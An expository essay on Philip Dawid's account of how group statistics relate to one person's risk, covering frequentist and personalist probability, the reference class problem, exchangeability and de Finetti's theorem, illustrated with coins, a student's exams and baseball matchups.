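# From group statistics to one person's risk: Dawid's Frequentist and Personalist readings of individual probability

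## What it means to give one person a probability

Individual risk is the probability, if there is one, that a particular person will have a given outcome, such as developing breast cancer or reoffending after release from prison. Doctors, insurers and courts routinely use such figures. The figures almost always come from data about groups, because a single person either has the outcome or does not, so there is no rate to observe. Philosophers of probability have long asked what would justify applying a group's rate to one of its members. The question also matters in practice wherever a statistical model is used to assign a probability to a particular person.

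In *On Individual Risk*, the Cambridge statistician Philip Dawid (2018) introduces the question with a brain-scanning study. Aharoni and colleagues scanned released offenders during a task that required responding to some signals and holding back at others, then followed them for four years. The estimated chance of rearrest was 52% for offenders with low activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region toward the front of the brain, and 31% for those with high activity. When Poldrack and colleagues later reanalyzed the data, adding the brain measure to the model improved predictive accuracy by less than 3%. Dawid sets such objections aside and supposes that the model fits well and its estimates are reliable, so that anyone can compute a reoffending rate for a man who has just left prison. He then asks whether that rate, which comes from an analysis of other people, is the right way to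 express the man's own risk.

### Outcome, individual risk, group rate, estimate

Part of the trouble is that people use the word "risk" for several different things. Imrey and Dawid (2014) complain about this in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* and say that statisticians do it no less often than anyone else. Their example is the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a scoring instrument that sorts violent offenders into nine categories, so a particular man might be placed in category 5.

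His *outcome* is whether he commits another violent act within the stated period, which statisticians write as 1 if he does and 0 if he does not. His *individual risk* is the probability that he in particular will commit such an act. It might be 0.2 or 0.7, and either outcome could still follow. The *group rate* is the fraction of all category 5 offenders, past, present and future, who reoffend. Nobody has observed that whole population, so researchers use an *estimate* from a sample of 116 category 5 offenders, 35% of whom committed further violence. A different 116 would very likely have given a different percentage. Imrey and Dawid point out that the same 116 might have too, if the authorities had detected some of the original offenses a few months later.

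A larger sample brings the estimate closer to the group rate. It does not bring anyone closer to the man. If each of the N members of a group has an individual risk, R₁, R₂ and so on up to R_N, then the group rate is simply their average:

R_G = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

Different sets of individual risks can have the same average. Suppose everyone in one group has a 0.35 risk of reoffending, while in another group half the members have a risk of 0.10 and the other half have a risk of 0.60. The average risk is 0.35 in both groups. If researchers draw members at random from either group and record one outcome for each, about 35 in every hundred will have reoffended. They cannot use the count to tell which group they are looking at, no matter how many members they draw.

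Even if we knew a man's individual risk, we could not be sure of his outcome. A fair coin has a 50% risk of landing tails, but nobody can reliably predict the next flip. The risk can still guide decisions. Imrey and Dawid remark that a 50% chance of an attempted murder within the week would make most people at least consider protective action.

Individual risk is the hardest of these four quantities to define, because it is not obvious what it would be a fraction of. Imrey and Dawid sketch one possibility. Each offender has a threshold for responding violently, which varies from day to day around a level typical of him. Provocations of varying strength occur partly by chance, and he turns violent when one exceeds his current threshold. His actual history is then one of many "life scenarios" that could have unfolded, and his individual risk is the share of them in which he reoffends. They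 think individual risk has no meaning in frequency terms without some model of this kind, though the risk itself may be impossible to observe. Dawid, writing alone, is skeptical of probabilities of this type. He finds the idea that a one-off probability is an average over imagined reruns of the world's weather "closer to science fiction than to real science", since we only ever observe one run. He does accept that a picture of a hundred possible futures, some red and some green, can help a patient understand a percentage.

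### The Frequentist and the Personalist

Whether a person can have a probability at all depends on what one takes probability to be, and two answers matter most here.

A Frequentist takes probability to be the long-run relative frequency of an outcome in repeated trials. If a coin is tossed N times and the fraction of heads, f_N, settles toward some value p as N grows without limit, then p is the probability of heads. Nobody can toss a coin forever, so the existence of the limit is an assumption, though the steadiness of real frequencies in long runs lends it some support. On this view, a probability belongs primarily to a sequence of trials rather than to any single trial. Richard von Mises, who tried to build the mathematics of probability on frequencies, accepted this consequence. He held in 1928 that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to a single person, even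 if we know that person's health and way of life in detail.

A Personalist takes probability to be a person's own degree of uncertainty, given that person's information, as shown in betting odds. A forecaster whose probability of rain tomorrow is 40% would regard 40 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Another forecaster may name another price, and so may the same one after looking at new satellite data, without either having made a mistake. The Personalist therefore has no difficulty with one-off events, and no use for an "unknown probability" either, because anyone who really had to bet would come up with a number. The difficulty lies in the other direction, in saying what such a number has to do with observed rates. (A theorem of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti supplies a link, under a condition.)

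Dawid calls a theory of probability "groupist" if it treats probability as fundamentally an attribute of groups, and "individualist" if it attaches probability to the single case. Frequency theories are groupist, and personal probability is individualist. Philosophers have also proposed *propensities* and *objective chances*, which are meant to be probabilities of single events that hold whatever anyone believes, but these proposals don't include a method for finding the values.

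It is unclear whether the models that produce risk scores describe individuals or groups. In the standard model of coin tossing, the symbol p attaches to each toss separately, which looks individualist, but many statisticians would say the model's only real content is the long-run frequency it implies. Dawid finds it remarkable how little statisticians discuss this. The same ambiguity arises in court. Classification of Violence Risk is a program whose results can inform expert testimony when a court considers confining someone to a psychiatric hospital. It typically gives the likelihood that a named person will commit a violent act in the coming months, with a best estimate of, for instance, 26%. That statement is about one person, but it comes from an analysis of groups, and its wording doesn't explain how a group result became an individual probability.

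One modest test applies to both a Frequentist's number and a Personalist's number. Dawid, using an idea from the philosopher Haim Gaifman, calls a value an *expert assignment* if you would adopt it as your own probability on learning it and nothing else. The name comes from a simple case in which a colleague began with exactly your opinions and has since seen more evidence. If you learn her probability, you should adopt it, because it takes account of evidence you have not seen.

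More than one value can pass this test. Two colleagues who have seen different evidence may hold different probabilities, and each is an expert assignment for you, because you should adopt whichever one you learn. So two different group rates may both be sensible probabilities to adopt for the same person. If you learn both colleagues' probabilities, you cannot simply average them, since the right answer depends on how much their evidence overlaps. Knowing that a colleague has a probability, without knowing its value, should not change yours. Suppose your probability is 0.3 and you know your colleague will report either 0.2 or 0.6. Then you must think the lower report three times as likely as the higher, because 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3.

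### The reference class problem

Using a group's rate as the probability for a single case requires choosing a group, called the *reference class*. The nineteenth-century English logician John Venn observed that every individual has indefinitely many attributes and so belongs to indefinitely many classes, with no logical ground for preferring one of them. Venn thought this was a mild problem when one class contains another, as men include Englishmen. It is worse when the classes merely overlap. In Venn's hypothetical example, nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, and nine in ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis) benefit from it. John Smith is a consumptive Englishman, and the two statistics, though both true, don't establish whether he is likely to benefit or suffer from living there.

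In an invented example, 100 of a town's 1,000 quarry workers died within ten years (10%), as did 20 of the 1,000 members of its swimming club (2%). Fifty people were in both groups, but nobody recorded how many of them died. Ruth now works at the quarry and swims at the club. Anywhere from none to twenty of the fifty could have died, so the rate among swimming quarry workers could be anything from 0 to 40%, and need not lie between the two groups' rates. Adding ten thousand more quarry workers to the records would not help unless someone also recorded which of them swam. Even then, Ruth would have other characteristics that might also affect her risk, such as diabetes or a mother who lived to 98, and the same question would arise about swimming quarry workers who shared them.

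The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this difficulty "the problem of the reference class" in a 1949 passage that writers on prediction still quote. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) quotes it alongside the example of an insurer who asks only for a client's age. The insurer calculates the client's risk from the rate for people born in that year, but would get a different risk from the rate for men, a group he also belongs to. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) quotes the passage too, along with a distinction between metaphysical and epistemic versions of the problem from *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007). The metaphysical version applies to anyone who believes that each event has one true probability fixed by frequencies, since they have to explain which of the many frequencies fixes it. The epistemic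 version is the practical question of which class to use when applying a table of rates to a person.

Höltgen adds that people who agree on a class may still get different numbers, since two mortality tables for consumptive Englishmen aged 50 may contain different ratios. Venn and Höltgen both offer advice on choosing, and Venn recommends the most specific class that still has enough cases. Such advice can make a choice reasonable, but it cannot make the chosen rate the only one that applies to John Smith.

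### Individualized risk and individual risk

In practice, people pick some attributes, find everyone in the data who shares them with the person in question, and apply that group's rate to the person. Imrey and Dawid call the result an *individualized risk*, to distinguish it from an individual risk. Every offender in category 5 receives the same 35%, whatever else is true of him. Imrey and Dawid say that the 35% "predicts" a new offender's risk and does not "estimate" it, because an estimate would need data on his own reoffending, and there are none yet. If nothing more is known about him, they consider it rational to use the group's figure. Adding attributes narrows the group, but the members of even the narrowest group differ from one another, and their individual risks may differ too.

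Angelina Jolie's account of her preventive double mastectomy shows how easily a group's frequency can be taken for one person's risk. She wrote in 2013 that she carried a faulty BRCA1 gene and that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, "although the risk is different in the case of each woman". That clause makes the 87% sound like a fact about her. Dawid thinks the number probably came from the website of Myriad Genetics, a testing company, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. Höltgen describes the likely procedure as a look-up, in which the doctors treated Jolie as a woman with the mutation and read off the figure for that category. By 2015 the US National Cancer Institute was putting the figure for women with a harmful BRCA1 mutation at 55 to 65%, although nothing in Jolie's genes had changed. Her doctors may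 still have been right to use the best class figure they had, and Dawid agrees that frequencies among people "like Angelina" are extremely helpful. He asks whether she or her doctors were right to take the number as her individual risk.

According to Dawid, a Frequentist who reads an individualized risk as an individual risk must believe that the chosen attributes capture all the relevant characteristics of the people. To do the same, a Personalist must have no further relevant information about the person or anyone else in the data, and must judge them all *exchangeable*, meaning that the Personalist's joint probabilities for their outcomes do not change when the cases are reordered.

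## A coin: what the Frequentist and the Personalist each require

Dawid introduces both conditions with a coin before he turns to people. Someone has tossed the coin so many times that we can take the long-run frequency of heads to be 0.3, and is about to toss it again. Almost anyone would put the probability of heads on this toss at 0.3. A Frequentist and a Personalist can both reach that number, but they need different assumptions.

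### The Frequentist: repeated trials under identical conditions

In frequency theory, the 0.3 describes the sequence of tosses, and the theory has no rule for applying it to a single toss. Counting only tosses that have actually happened doesn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out that, on that definition, a coin tossed exactly once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias.

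The overall frequency can also be a bad guide to a particular toss. Suppose a coin lands heads on 20% of the odd-numbered tosses and 40% of the even-numbered ones. The limiting frequency is 0.3, but someone who knew the pattern would use 0.2 when betting on toss 1,001. Von Mises excluded sequences like this one by reserving the word "probability" for *collectives*, infinite sequences that satisfy two axioms. The frequency of each outcome must converge to a limit, and it must converge to the same limit in every infinite subsequence that can be picked out by a rule using only a toss's position and the results before it. "Every second toss" is such a rule, and so is "every toss that follows three tails". If the limit for heads in a collective is 0.3, it is 0.3 in all of these subsequences, so a gambler gains nothing by using such a rule to choose when to bet. But even in a collective, von Mises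 refused to give the next toss a probability of its own.

Most statisticians would use the *Bernoulli model*, in which every toss has the same probability p of landing heads and the tosses are independent, so the results of some don't affect the probabilities for the others. The probability of a particular sequence of N results with h heads is then p^h (1 − p)^(N−h). By the law of large numbers, the model implies with probability 1 that the frequency of heads converges to p. It also assigns probability p to heads on toss 1,001. But this assumes that toss 1,001 has the same probability of heads as the other tosses, which the Frequentist needs to justify.

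According to Dawid, most people would accept the step to a single toss if all the tosses, including the one in question, are "repeated trials of the same phenomenon under identical conditions". He doesn't analyze the phrase closely, but he takes it to contain a basic assumption, *identity of all relevant characteristics*. A characteristic is relevant if it bears on the outcome. The tosses may take place on different days of the week, provided the day makes no difference to how the coin lands. They may not differ in the weighting of the coin or the style of the flip, if those matter. (Whether 0.3 would survive a complete physical description of each toss is a further question.)

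This condition concerns the tosses themselves, so it can fail without anyone noticing. If the thrower changes grip on toss 1,001, and the grip affects the result, the Frequentist is not justified in using 0.3 for that toss, even if nobody saw the change. A long record offers some reassurance if a statistician searches it for patterns and finds none. But the record does not include the next toss, and the Frequentist has to assume that this toss resembles the others.

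### The Personalist: why the tosses cannot be independent

A Personalist can bet on a coin she has never seen. If she has no reason to favor heads or tails, her price will be close to 0.5.

Frequencies become relevant when she considers several tosses together. Her probabilities are supposed to cover every combination of results, such as HHTTHTH on the first seven tosses. They therefore determine her conditional probabilities, including the probability she would give to heads on toss 101 if the first hundred tosses had produced 75 heads and 25 tails. Dawid suggests that a person who started near 0.5 might well move to near 0.75 after seeing those results.

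She could not make that move if she treated the tosses as independent. Her probability for heads on toss 101 would then be the same whatever happened on the first 100, so she would still bet at 0.5 whether those tosses gave 75 heads or 100. Bernardo and Smith explain in *Bayesian Theory* (2000) that a person whose probabilities have this form cannot learn from experience within the sequence.

The Frequentist also models the tosses as independent, but can still learn from them by treating p as an unknown constant and using the data to estimate it. The tosses are independent for each fixed value of p. A Personalist does not treat p as an unknown constant, but her uncertainty about what sort of coin it is makes the tosses dependent for her.

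Suppose she thinks the coin is equally likely to be one of two types, which land heads 30% and 70% of the time. If she knew the type, she would treat the tosses as independent. Since she doesn't, her probability of heads on the first toss is 0.5, and her probability of two heads in a row is ½ × 0.3² + ½ × 0.7² = 0.29. Her probability of a second head after a first is therefore 0.29 / 0.5 = 0.58. The first head makes her think the 70% type is more likely, so she will pay more for a bet on another head.

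### Exchangeability

The Personalist therefore needs an assumption weaker than independence that still connects the tosses in a simple way. De Finetti proposed that their order might not matter to her.

Let X_i be 1 if toss i lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. In the definition that Kirsch (2018), in *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem*, uses, specialized here to a coin, the tosses X₁, …, X_N are *exchangeable* if, for every possible list of results x₁, …, x_N and every reordering π of the numbers 1 to N,

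P(X₁ = x₁, …, X_N = x_N) = P(X_π(1) = x₁, …, X_π(N) = x_N).

An infinite sequence is exchangeable if this equation holds for every N. Here P stands for one person's probabilities, so the same tosses can be exchangeable for her but not for someone else.

The sequences HHTTHTH and HTHHTHT each contain four heads and three tails. If the Personalist considers the tosses exchangeable, she must give these two sequences, and the other 33 with four heads, the same probability. Each gets 1/35 of the probability she gives to four heads in seven tosses. She is free to choose that total, but before seeing any results she must give every toss the same probability of heads and every pair of tosses the same probability of two heads.

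Bernardo and Smith use the example of a thumb tack, with "point up" in place of heads. If the tack is tossed in much the same way each time, Bernardo and Smith expect most observers to judge the tosses exchangeable, whatever probabilities those observers assign to the results. They then suppose that the odd-numbered tosses use an all-metal tack and the even-numbered tosses a plastic-coated one. Many people would still judge the odd tosses exchangeable with one another, and likewise the even tosses, but would be reluctant to judge all the tosses exchangeable together.

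Dawid's example of a failure of exchangeability is a coin that wears with use and becomes more and more likely to land heads. Suppose a Personalist gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss and, because of wear, 0.6 on the second, whatever the first result was. Her probability is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for tails followed by heads and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for heads followed by tails. Both sequences contain one head, but she would pay more for a bet on tails followed by heads, so the tosses aren't exchangeable for her.

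### De Finetti's theorem

A finite case shows how exchangeability connects a group rate to a single toss. Suppose there will be 1,000 tosses and a Personalist judges them exchangeable, which does not require her to assume that they are physically alike. She then learns that 300 of them will land heads, but not which ones. Because she considers every order of the 300 heads and 700 tails equally likely, her probability of heads on any particular toss is 0.3.

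The tosses are not independent for her at this point. They behave like draws without replacement from an urn containing 300 balls marked H and 700 marked T. Once the first toss has landed heads, 299 heads remain among 999 tosses, so her probability of heads on the second toss falls from 0.3 to 0.2993. With a million tosses and 300,000 heads, the fall would be about a thousand times smaller. Bernardo and Smith's proof of de Finetti's theorem takes this approach, letting the number of balls grow without limit so that drawing without replacement becomes equivalent to drawing with replacement.

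In practice nobody tells her the proportion of heads, so she has to average over the proportions she considers possible. De Finetti proved around 1930 that, if an infinite sequence of tosses is exchangeable for her, her probabilities must have exactly this form. There is a probability distribution μ over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every N and every sequence of N results with h heads,

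P(X₁ = x₁, …, X_N = x_N) = ∫₀¹ p^h (1 − p)^(N−h) dμ(p).

The expression inside the integral is the Bernoulli model's probability for the sequence. The integral averages this probability over the possible values of p, weighted by μ. In the example with two types of coin, μ puts half its weight on 0.3 and half on 0.7.

She does not have to assume μ separately, because her bets on observable results already determine it. In his proof, Kirsch recovers μ from her probabilities for runs of heads. Her probability for k heads in a row is the average of p^k under μ, and the averages for all k = 1, 2, 3, … together determine μ.

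She must therefore give probability 1 to the coin's frequency of heads settling toward some limit p, and μ expresses her uncertainty about p. If she learned only the value of p, she would then treat the tosses as independent, each with probability p of landing heads. For example, if she learned that the long-run frequency was 0.3, her probability of heads on the next toss would be 0.3. The long-run frequency is therefore an expert assignment for her.

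The theorem commits the Personalist to believing that the limiting frequency exists, but that belief can be false. *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (Dawid, 2004) rejects reading the theorem as a proof that the coin really has a physical probability p. If someone secretly alternated between two coins with different biases, using each for ten times as many tosses as the one before, the running frequency would swing back and forth forever. A Personalist unaware of the switching could reasonably judge the tosses exchangeable, and she would then be wrongly certain that the frequency would converge.

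Dawid also calls exchangeability physically untestable, because it is a feature of someone's opinions. Evidence can still count against it. If 1,000 tosses gave 500 tails followed by 500 heads, anyone who had judged them exchangeable would have to admit that something very improbable had happened. She would have given that order the same probability as each of the vast number of other ways to arrange 500 heads among 1,000 tosses.

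### The theorem with numbers

Suppose a Personalist spreads μ evenly over all the values from 0 to 1. The integral then works out to

P(a particular sequence with h heads in N tosses) = h! (N − h)! / (N + 1)!

For HHTTHTH, with h = 4 and N = 7, this is 4! × 3! / 8! = 144 / 40,320 = 1/280. HTHHTHT has the same probability, as exchangeability requires. Thirty-five sequences contain four heads, so her probability of four heads in any order is 35/280, or 1/8. She gives 1/8 to every other number of heads from zero to seven as well. (Thomas Bayes, as Dawid notes, reasoned in the opposite direction. He began from the judgment that every number of successes is equally probable and derived the even distribution for p from it.)

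Someone certain that the coin is fair would give every sequence of seven tosses the same probability, 1/128. The Personalist with the even distribution gives 1/280 to HHTTHTH but 1/8 to seven heads in a row, because she allows for the possibility that the coin nearly always lands heads.

Now let her see 75 heads and 25 tails in the first hundred tosses. Her probability for heads on the next toss is the probability of that record followed by a head, divided by the probability of the record alone:

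(76! × 25! / 102!) / (75! × 25! / 101!) = 76/102 ≈ 0.745.

The answer depends only on how many of the hundred tosses were heads, not on their order. In general, the answer after h heads in N tosses is (h + 1) / (N + 2), which is ½ before she has seen any tosses and approaches the observed frequency as N grows.

The figure of 0.745 depends on μ as well as on the data. A second Personalist, who has handled many coins and thinks this one is probably close to fair, might have a μ concentrated around 0.5, with the same weight as a hundred earlier tosses with fifty heads. After the same record, he would bet at (75 + 50) / (100 + 100) = 0.625. Both judge the tosses exchangeable, and neither has made a mistake. If the record grows to 7,500 heads in 10,000 tosses, their probabilities become 0.750 and 0.748.

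### When the sequence is finite

De Finetti's theorem assumes that the sequence could go on forever, but nobody observes an infinite sequence. Bernardo and Smith defend the assumption as a convenience, since it is often hard to name the largest possible number of tosses. But the proof needs the assumption, because the theorem can fail for a sequence of fixed length.

In their counterexample, a person knows that three tosses of a coin will include exactly two heads. She gives probability 1/3 to each of HHT, HTH and THH, and 0 to every other sequence. The tosses are exchangeable for her, but no average of Bernoulli models gives these probabilities. If the probability of heads, p, is between 0 and 1, three heads are possible, and if p is 0 or 1, exactly two heads are impossible.

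She can't even add a fourth toss and keep all four exchangeable. THHT would need the same probability as TTHH, which is 0 because TTH has probability 0. So all of the 1/3 she gives to THH would have to go to THHH. But THHH would need the same probability as HHHT, which is also 0 because HHH has probability 0.

Such cases arise when someone knows the total in advance. If she knows that a small pack holds two red cards and one black, each red card she sees makes another red less likely. In an infinite exchangeable sequence, however, a head can never make the next head less likely.

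Persi Diaconis and David Freedman worked out how much this matters in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). Suppose a Personalist judges n results exchangeable, and each result has c possible values. Her probabilities for the first k results then lie within 2ck/n of some average of independent-trials models, by a standard measure of distance between distributions. For a coin, c is 2, so the bound is 4k/n. If she judges 4,000 tosses exchangeable, her probability for any event involving the first ten differs by at most 0.01 from what a suitable average of Bernoulli models would give. Diaconis and Freedman also show that the bound cannot shrink faster than k/n. The approximation is good for a few tosses out of many but may be poor for the whole set.

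Vovk (2025), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, gives an example of the gap between exchangeability and the Bernoulli model. Suppose someone decides to toss a coin exactly 1,000 times and gets exactly 500 heads. Under any Bernoulli model, whatever the value of p, the probability of this result is at most about 2.5%, so it is statistically significant evidence that the tosses were not independent with a common p. It is no evidence against exchangeability, because a person can consistently be certain of 500 heads and consider every order of them equally likely. Vovk adds that the gap depends on fixing the number of tosses in advance. If the results arrive one at a time with no set end, and the person judges all the potential results exchangeable, de Finetti's theorem applies again.

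Independence fails in these examples, but the step from the group's rate to one toss holds for any number of tosses. This is because a person who judges n results exchangeable and learns only that h of them are heads must give each toss a probability of exactly h/n of being heads.

### Facts about the tosses and information about them

Even for coins, the Frequentist's condition can fail while the Personalist's holds. Suppose that before each toss an assistant picks at random, out of sight, one of two coins that land heads 20% and 40% of the time, so that 30% of tosses land heads in the long run. A Frequentist who looks at the tosses one by one cannot call them identical, because they differ in a relevant characteristic, which coin is tossed. A Personalist who cannot see the coins has no reason to distinguish one toss from another, so she can judge them exchangeable. Once she learns the long-run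 frequency, she should bet on heads at a probability of 0.3.

If the assistant then shows her that the next toss will use the 20% coin, she should bet at 0.2. The coins have not changed, but she can no longer treat that toss as exchangeable with the others. Dawid stresses that a judgment of exchangeability always depends on the judge's current information, so new information can undo it.

A Frequentist could defend 0.3 as the rate for this kind of trial by describing the trial as "pick a coin at random and toss it", which is the same every time. But the next toss is also a toss of the 20% coin, and the rate for trials of that kind is 0.2, so the Frequentist still faces the reference class problem.

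Dawid calls exchangeability a much weaker requirement than identity of all relevant characteristics. It is usually easier to meet, because a Personalist who doesn't know how the tosses differ can still regard them as exchangeable. But identity doesn't guarantee exchangeability. If a Personalist wrongly believes that a perfectly stable coin is wearing out, its tosses meet the Frequentist's condition but aren't exchangeable for her.

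She also may not ignore an inconvenient difference that she knows about. In his lecture *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*, Dawid (2018) insisted that "subjective" does not mean that anything goes, and that a person's description of the world should take full account of what they know about it.

Exchangeability is a personal judgment, but Dawid argues that people can share it without sharing a distribution for p. The two Personalists who bet at 0.745 and 0.625 after the same hundred tosses disagree about μ, but they agree that the tosses follow a Bernoulli model with some p and that anyone who learned p should bet at p. Dawid has called such a model *intersubjective*, because everyone who judges the tosses exchangeable must accept it. For all of them, the long-run frequency is an expert assignment for each toss.

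Someone who believes the coin is wearing out does not belong to this group. Even if she learned that heads would come up 30% of the time in the long run, her betting probability for heads on an early toss would be below 0.3, because she expects the coin to reach that rate only after a lot of wear.

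## A student's examination: one person, several group frequencies

Dawid next considers Karl, a student about to sit a Statistics examination. A judge wants to give a probability that Karl will fail. She knows how often other students fail, but students differ from one another more obviously than tosses of the same coin do.

### Students who differ can still be exchangeable

Suppose that a very large number of students, including Karl, sit one examination and 30% of them fail. A Frequentist can't simply take 0.3 as Karl's probability of failing, because that would require the students to be alike in all relevant characteristics. Their abilities differ and affect the result, even if nobody knows which students are better.

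The Personalist's condition can still hold. Suppose the judge has only a list of names. She believes that half the students are strong and half are weak, and she would give a strong student a 0.2 probability of failing and a weak one 0.4. She cannot tell from the names which students are strong, so swapping names would not change her bets, and the students are exchangeable for her. By de Finetti's theorem, once she learns the overall failure rate, it becomes her probability for Karl. She can also calculate this probability directly as ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.3. It reflects her uncertainty about both his ability and his result. If she knew which type he was, she would use 0.2 or 0.4 instead.

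Some statisticians have taken "exchangeable" to mean "identical". In 1972 Oscar Kempthorne asked whether it was realistic to treat schools as exchangeable when the records showed that they differed widely. Gelman (2022), in *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling*, replies that Kempthorne was right to bring in subject knowledge but "completely wrong" about what the word meant. Schools can differ widely and still be exchangeable for someone who can't tell which are better. But someone who has read the records Kempthorne mentioned can tell. Gelman's remedy is to include that information in the model, for example by using a school's previous results as a predictor.

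### Learning that Karl is bright

Suppose a teacher now tells the judge that Karl is one of the strong students. The judge's probability that he will fail drops from 0.3 to 0.2, though she still believes that 30% of all the students will fail.

Swapping the names now changes her probabilities. She gives a probability of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 to Karl failing and Anna passing, and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to Karl passing and Anna failing. Before the teacher spoke, she gave each outcome 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

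Information about other students can also change the judge's probability that Karl fails. Suppose a class of ten has exactly five strong students, and the judge learns that Anna is weak but nothing about Karl. Five of the other nine students are strong, so the probability falls slightly, to (5 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.4) / 9 ≈ 0.29. The judge still regards Karl as exchangeable with the other eight students, but not with Anna.

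After the news about Karl, the judge could treat him as exchangeable only with the other strong students and use their failure rate of 20%. Choosing such a group for a real person is much harder. But several rates can apply to Karl even if the judge has learned nothing to distinguish him from anyone else.

### Four failure rates for one examination

Dawid now has the same students sit a large number of papers. The judge believes some papers are harder than others, but doesn't know which. The results form a grid with a row for each student, a column for each paper, and a pass or fail in each cell. Her probabilities for the whole grid stay the same if someone shuffles the names of the students or the names of the papers.

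Suppose that, in the long run, Karl fails 20% of his papers, 50% of students fail Statistics, and 30% of all the results in the grid are fails. Dawid also supposes that students may resit each paper as often as they like, and that the judge considers Karl's repeated attempts at Statistics exchangeable. Suppose he fails 45% of those attempts. The judge's bet on Karl failing Statistics should depend on which of these invented figures she learns.

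| The only rate the judge learns | Her probability that Karl fails Statistics |
|---|---|
| 30% of all results are fails | 0.30 |
| Karl fails 20% of his papers | 0.20 |
| 50% of students fail Statistics | 0.50 |
| Karl fails 45% of his attempts at Statistics | 0.45 |

Each rate is an expert assignment. The 20% qualifies because she considers Karl's results exchangeable across papers, including Statistics, and the 50% qualifies because she considers the students, including Karl, exchangeable. She can accept both as expert assignments, just as she could accept the probabilities given by two colleagues who had seen different evidence. Exchangeability justifies using each rate on its own, but it doesn't make any of them *the* probability that Karl will fail.

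If she learns both the 20% and the 50%, she has the same problem Venn had with his consumptive Englishman. Karl's attempt at Statistics belongs both to the class of Karl's results and to the class of Statistics results, and the two classes have different rates.

### Combining the rates

Pollock (2007) points out in *Probable Probabilities* that the rules of probability are almost no help here. As with the quarry workers who swam, the rates in two classes don't determine the rate in their overlap, which here can be anything from 0 to 1. Karl could fail Statistics every time and hardly affect either rate, because he takes many other papers and Statistics has many other candidates.

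Averaging 20% and 50% gives 35%, but this ignores the overall failure rate. If half of all results were fails, Statistics would be no harder than a typical paper, and the judge would have no reason to move from Karl's own 20%. If 20% of all results were fails, Karl would be a typical student, and 50% would be the natural answer. The overall rate is actually 30%, so Karl is better than most students and Statistics is harder than most papers.

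A simple way to allow for both facts is to use *odds*, the probability of failing divided by the probability of passing. Karl's odds of failing across his papers are 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4, and the overall odds are 0.3 / 0.7 = 3/7, so Karl's odds are 7/12 of the overall odds. In Statistics the odds are 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. If Karl has the same advantage there as elsewhere, his odds of failing Statistics are 7/12, a probability of 7/19, or about 37%.

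Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so statisticians call this an additive log-odds model:

log-odds(Karl in Statistics) = log-odds(Karl) + log-odds(Statistics) − log-odds(overall)

With these figures, the right-hand side is −1.386 + 0 + 0.847 = −0.539, which again gives about 37%. The Rasch model, which researchers use to analyze tests, has the same additive form. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025) explains that the probability of a correct answer in this model depends only on the difference between the person's ability and the question's difficulty.

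Pollock reaches the same formula by another route and shows that it is exactly right under two conditions. Among all the failed attempts in the grid, knowing that an attempt was Karl's must not change the probability that it was in Statistics, and the same must hold among all the passes. Suppose, for example, that 21% of all attempts are in Statistics. Given the rates above, Statistics then accounts for 35% of all fails and 15% of all passes. If Karl has made 100 attempts, with 20 fails and 80 passes, the conditions imply that 7 of his fails and 12 of his passes were in Statistics. He has therefore failed 7 of his 19 Statistics attempts, or 37%.

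Pollock thinks it is reasonable to expect such conditions to hold when we have no information to the contrary, but in Karl's case we may have some. The conditions imply that 19 of his 100 attempts were in Statistics, compared with 21 in every 100 for students as a whole. If all students sit the papers in the same proportions, Karl must also have made 21 attempts in Statistics, so the two conditions can't both be exactly true.

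A strong student's advantage also need not be a constant ratio of odds. Suppose that half the students are strong, like Karl, and half are weak, and that half the papers are hard, like Statistics, and half are easy. The table gives the failure rates under three assumptions about how the strong students compare with the weak ones.

| What stays the same on hard and easy papers | Strong, hard paper | Strong, easy paper | Weak, hard paper | Weak, easy paper |
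|---|---|---|---|---|
| The difference in percentage points | 40% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| The ratio of the failure rates | 33% | 7% | 67% | 13% |
| The ratio of the odds | 35% | 5% | 65% | 15% |

In every row, strong students fail 20% of their papers, half the students fail a hard paper, and 30% of all results are fails. But the probability that Karl fails Statistics is 40% in the first row, 33% in the second and 35% in the third. The third row uses the log-odds model but doesn't give the quick calculation's 37%, because that calculation treats the overall 30% as the failure rate of one typical student on one typical paper. The 30% is an average over different students and papers, and odds don't average the way percentages do.

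So the three rates don't determine the answer, and 37% depends on the model the judge chose. The rest of the grid could help her choose. If strong students never failed the easy papers, for example, that would favor the first row.

Baseball analysts face the same problem when they predict how a particular batter will do against a particular pitcher. They know the batter's rate, the pitcher's rate and the league average, and many combine the three with "log5", a formula equivalent to the log-odds calculation for Karl. *Bias in the log5 estimation of outcome of batter/pitcher matchups* tested the formula on home runs in the 1996 to 2013 seasons. It selected batters who hit unusually many home runs and pitchers who allowed unusually many, then compared the formula's predictions with what happened when they met in the following season. The predictions were too high for all 18 seasons. The formula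 may not account for all of the excess, because players selected for an extreme season tend to be less extreme in the next.

The same paper proposes another way to combine the three rates, the Morey-Z formula, which can give very different results from log5 in extreme cases. For a record-breaking home run hitter moved to a league where home runs were very rare, log5 could predict about 300 home runs in 500 at-bats, while Morey-Z predicted roughly 75. *Matchup Probabilities in Major League Baseball* derives a more general version of log5, which covers walks, singles and other results as well as home runs, and finds it accurate on data from the 2012 season, though a formula that works well for most pairs of players can still fail for the most unusual ones.

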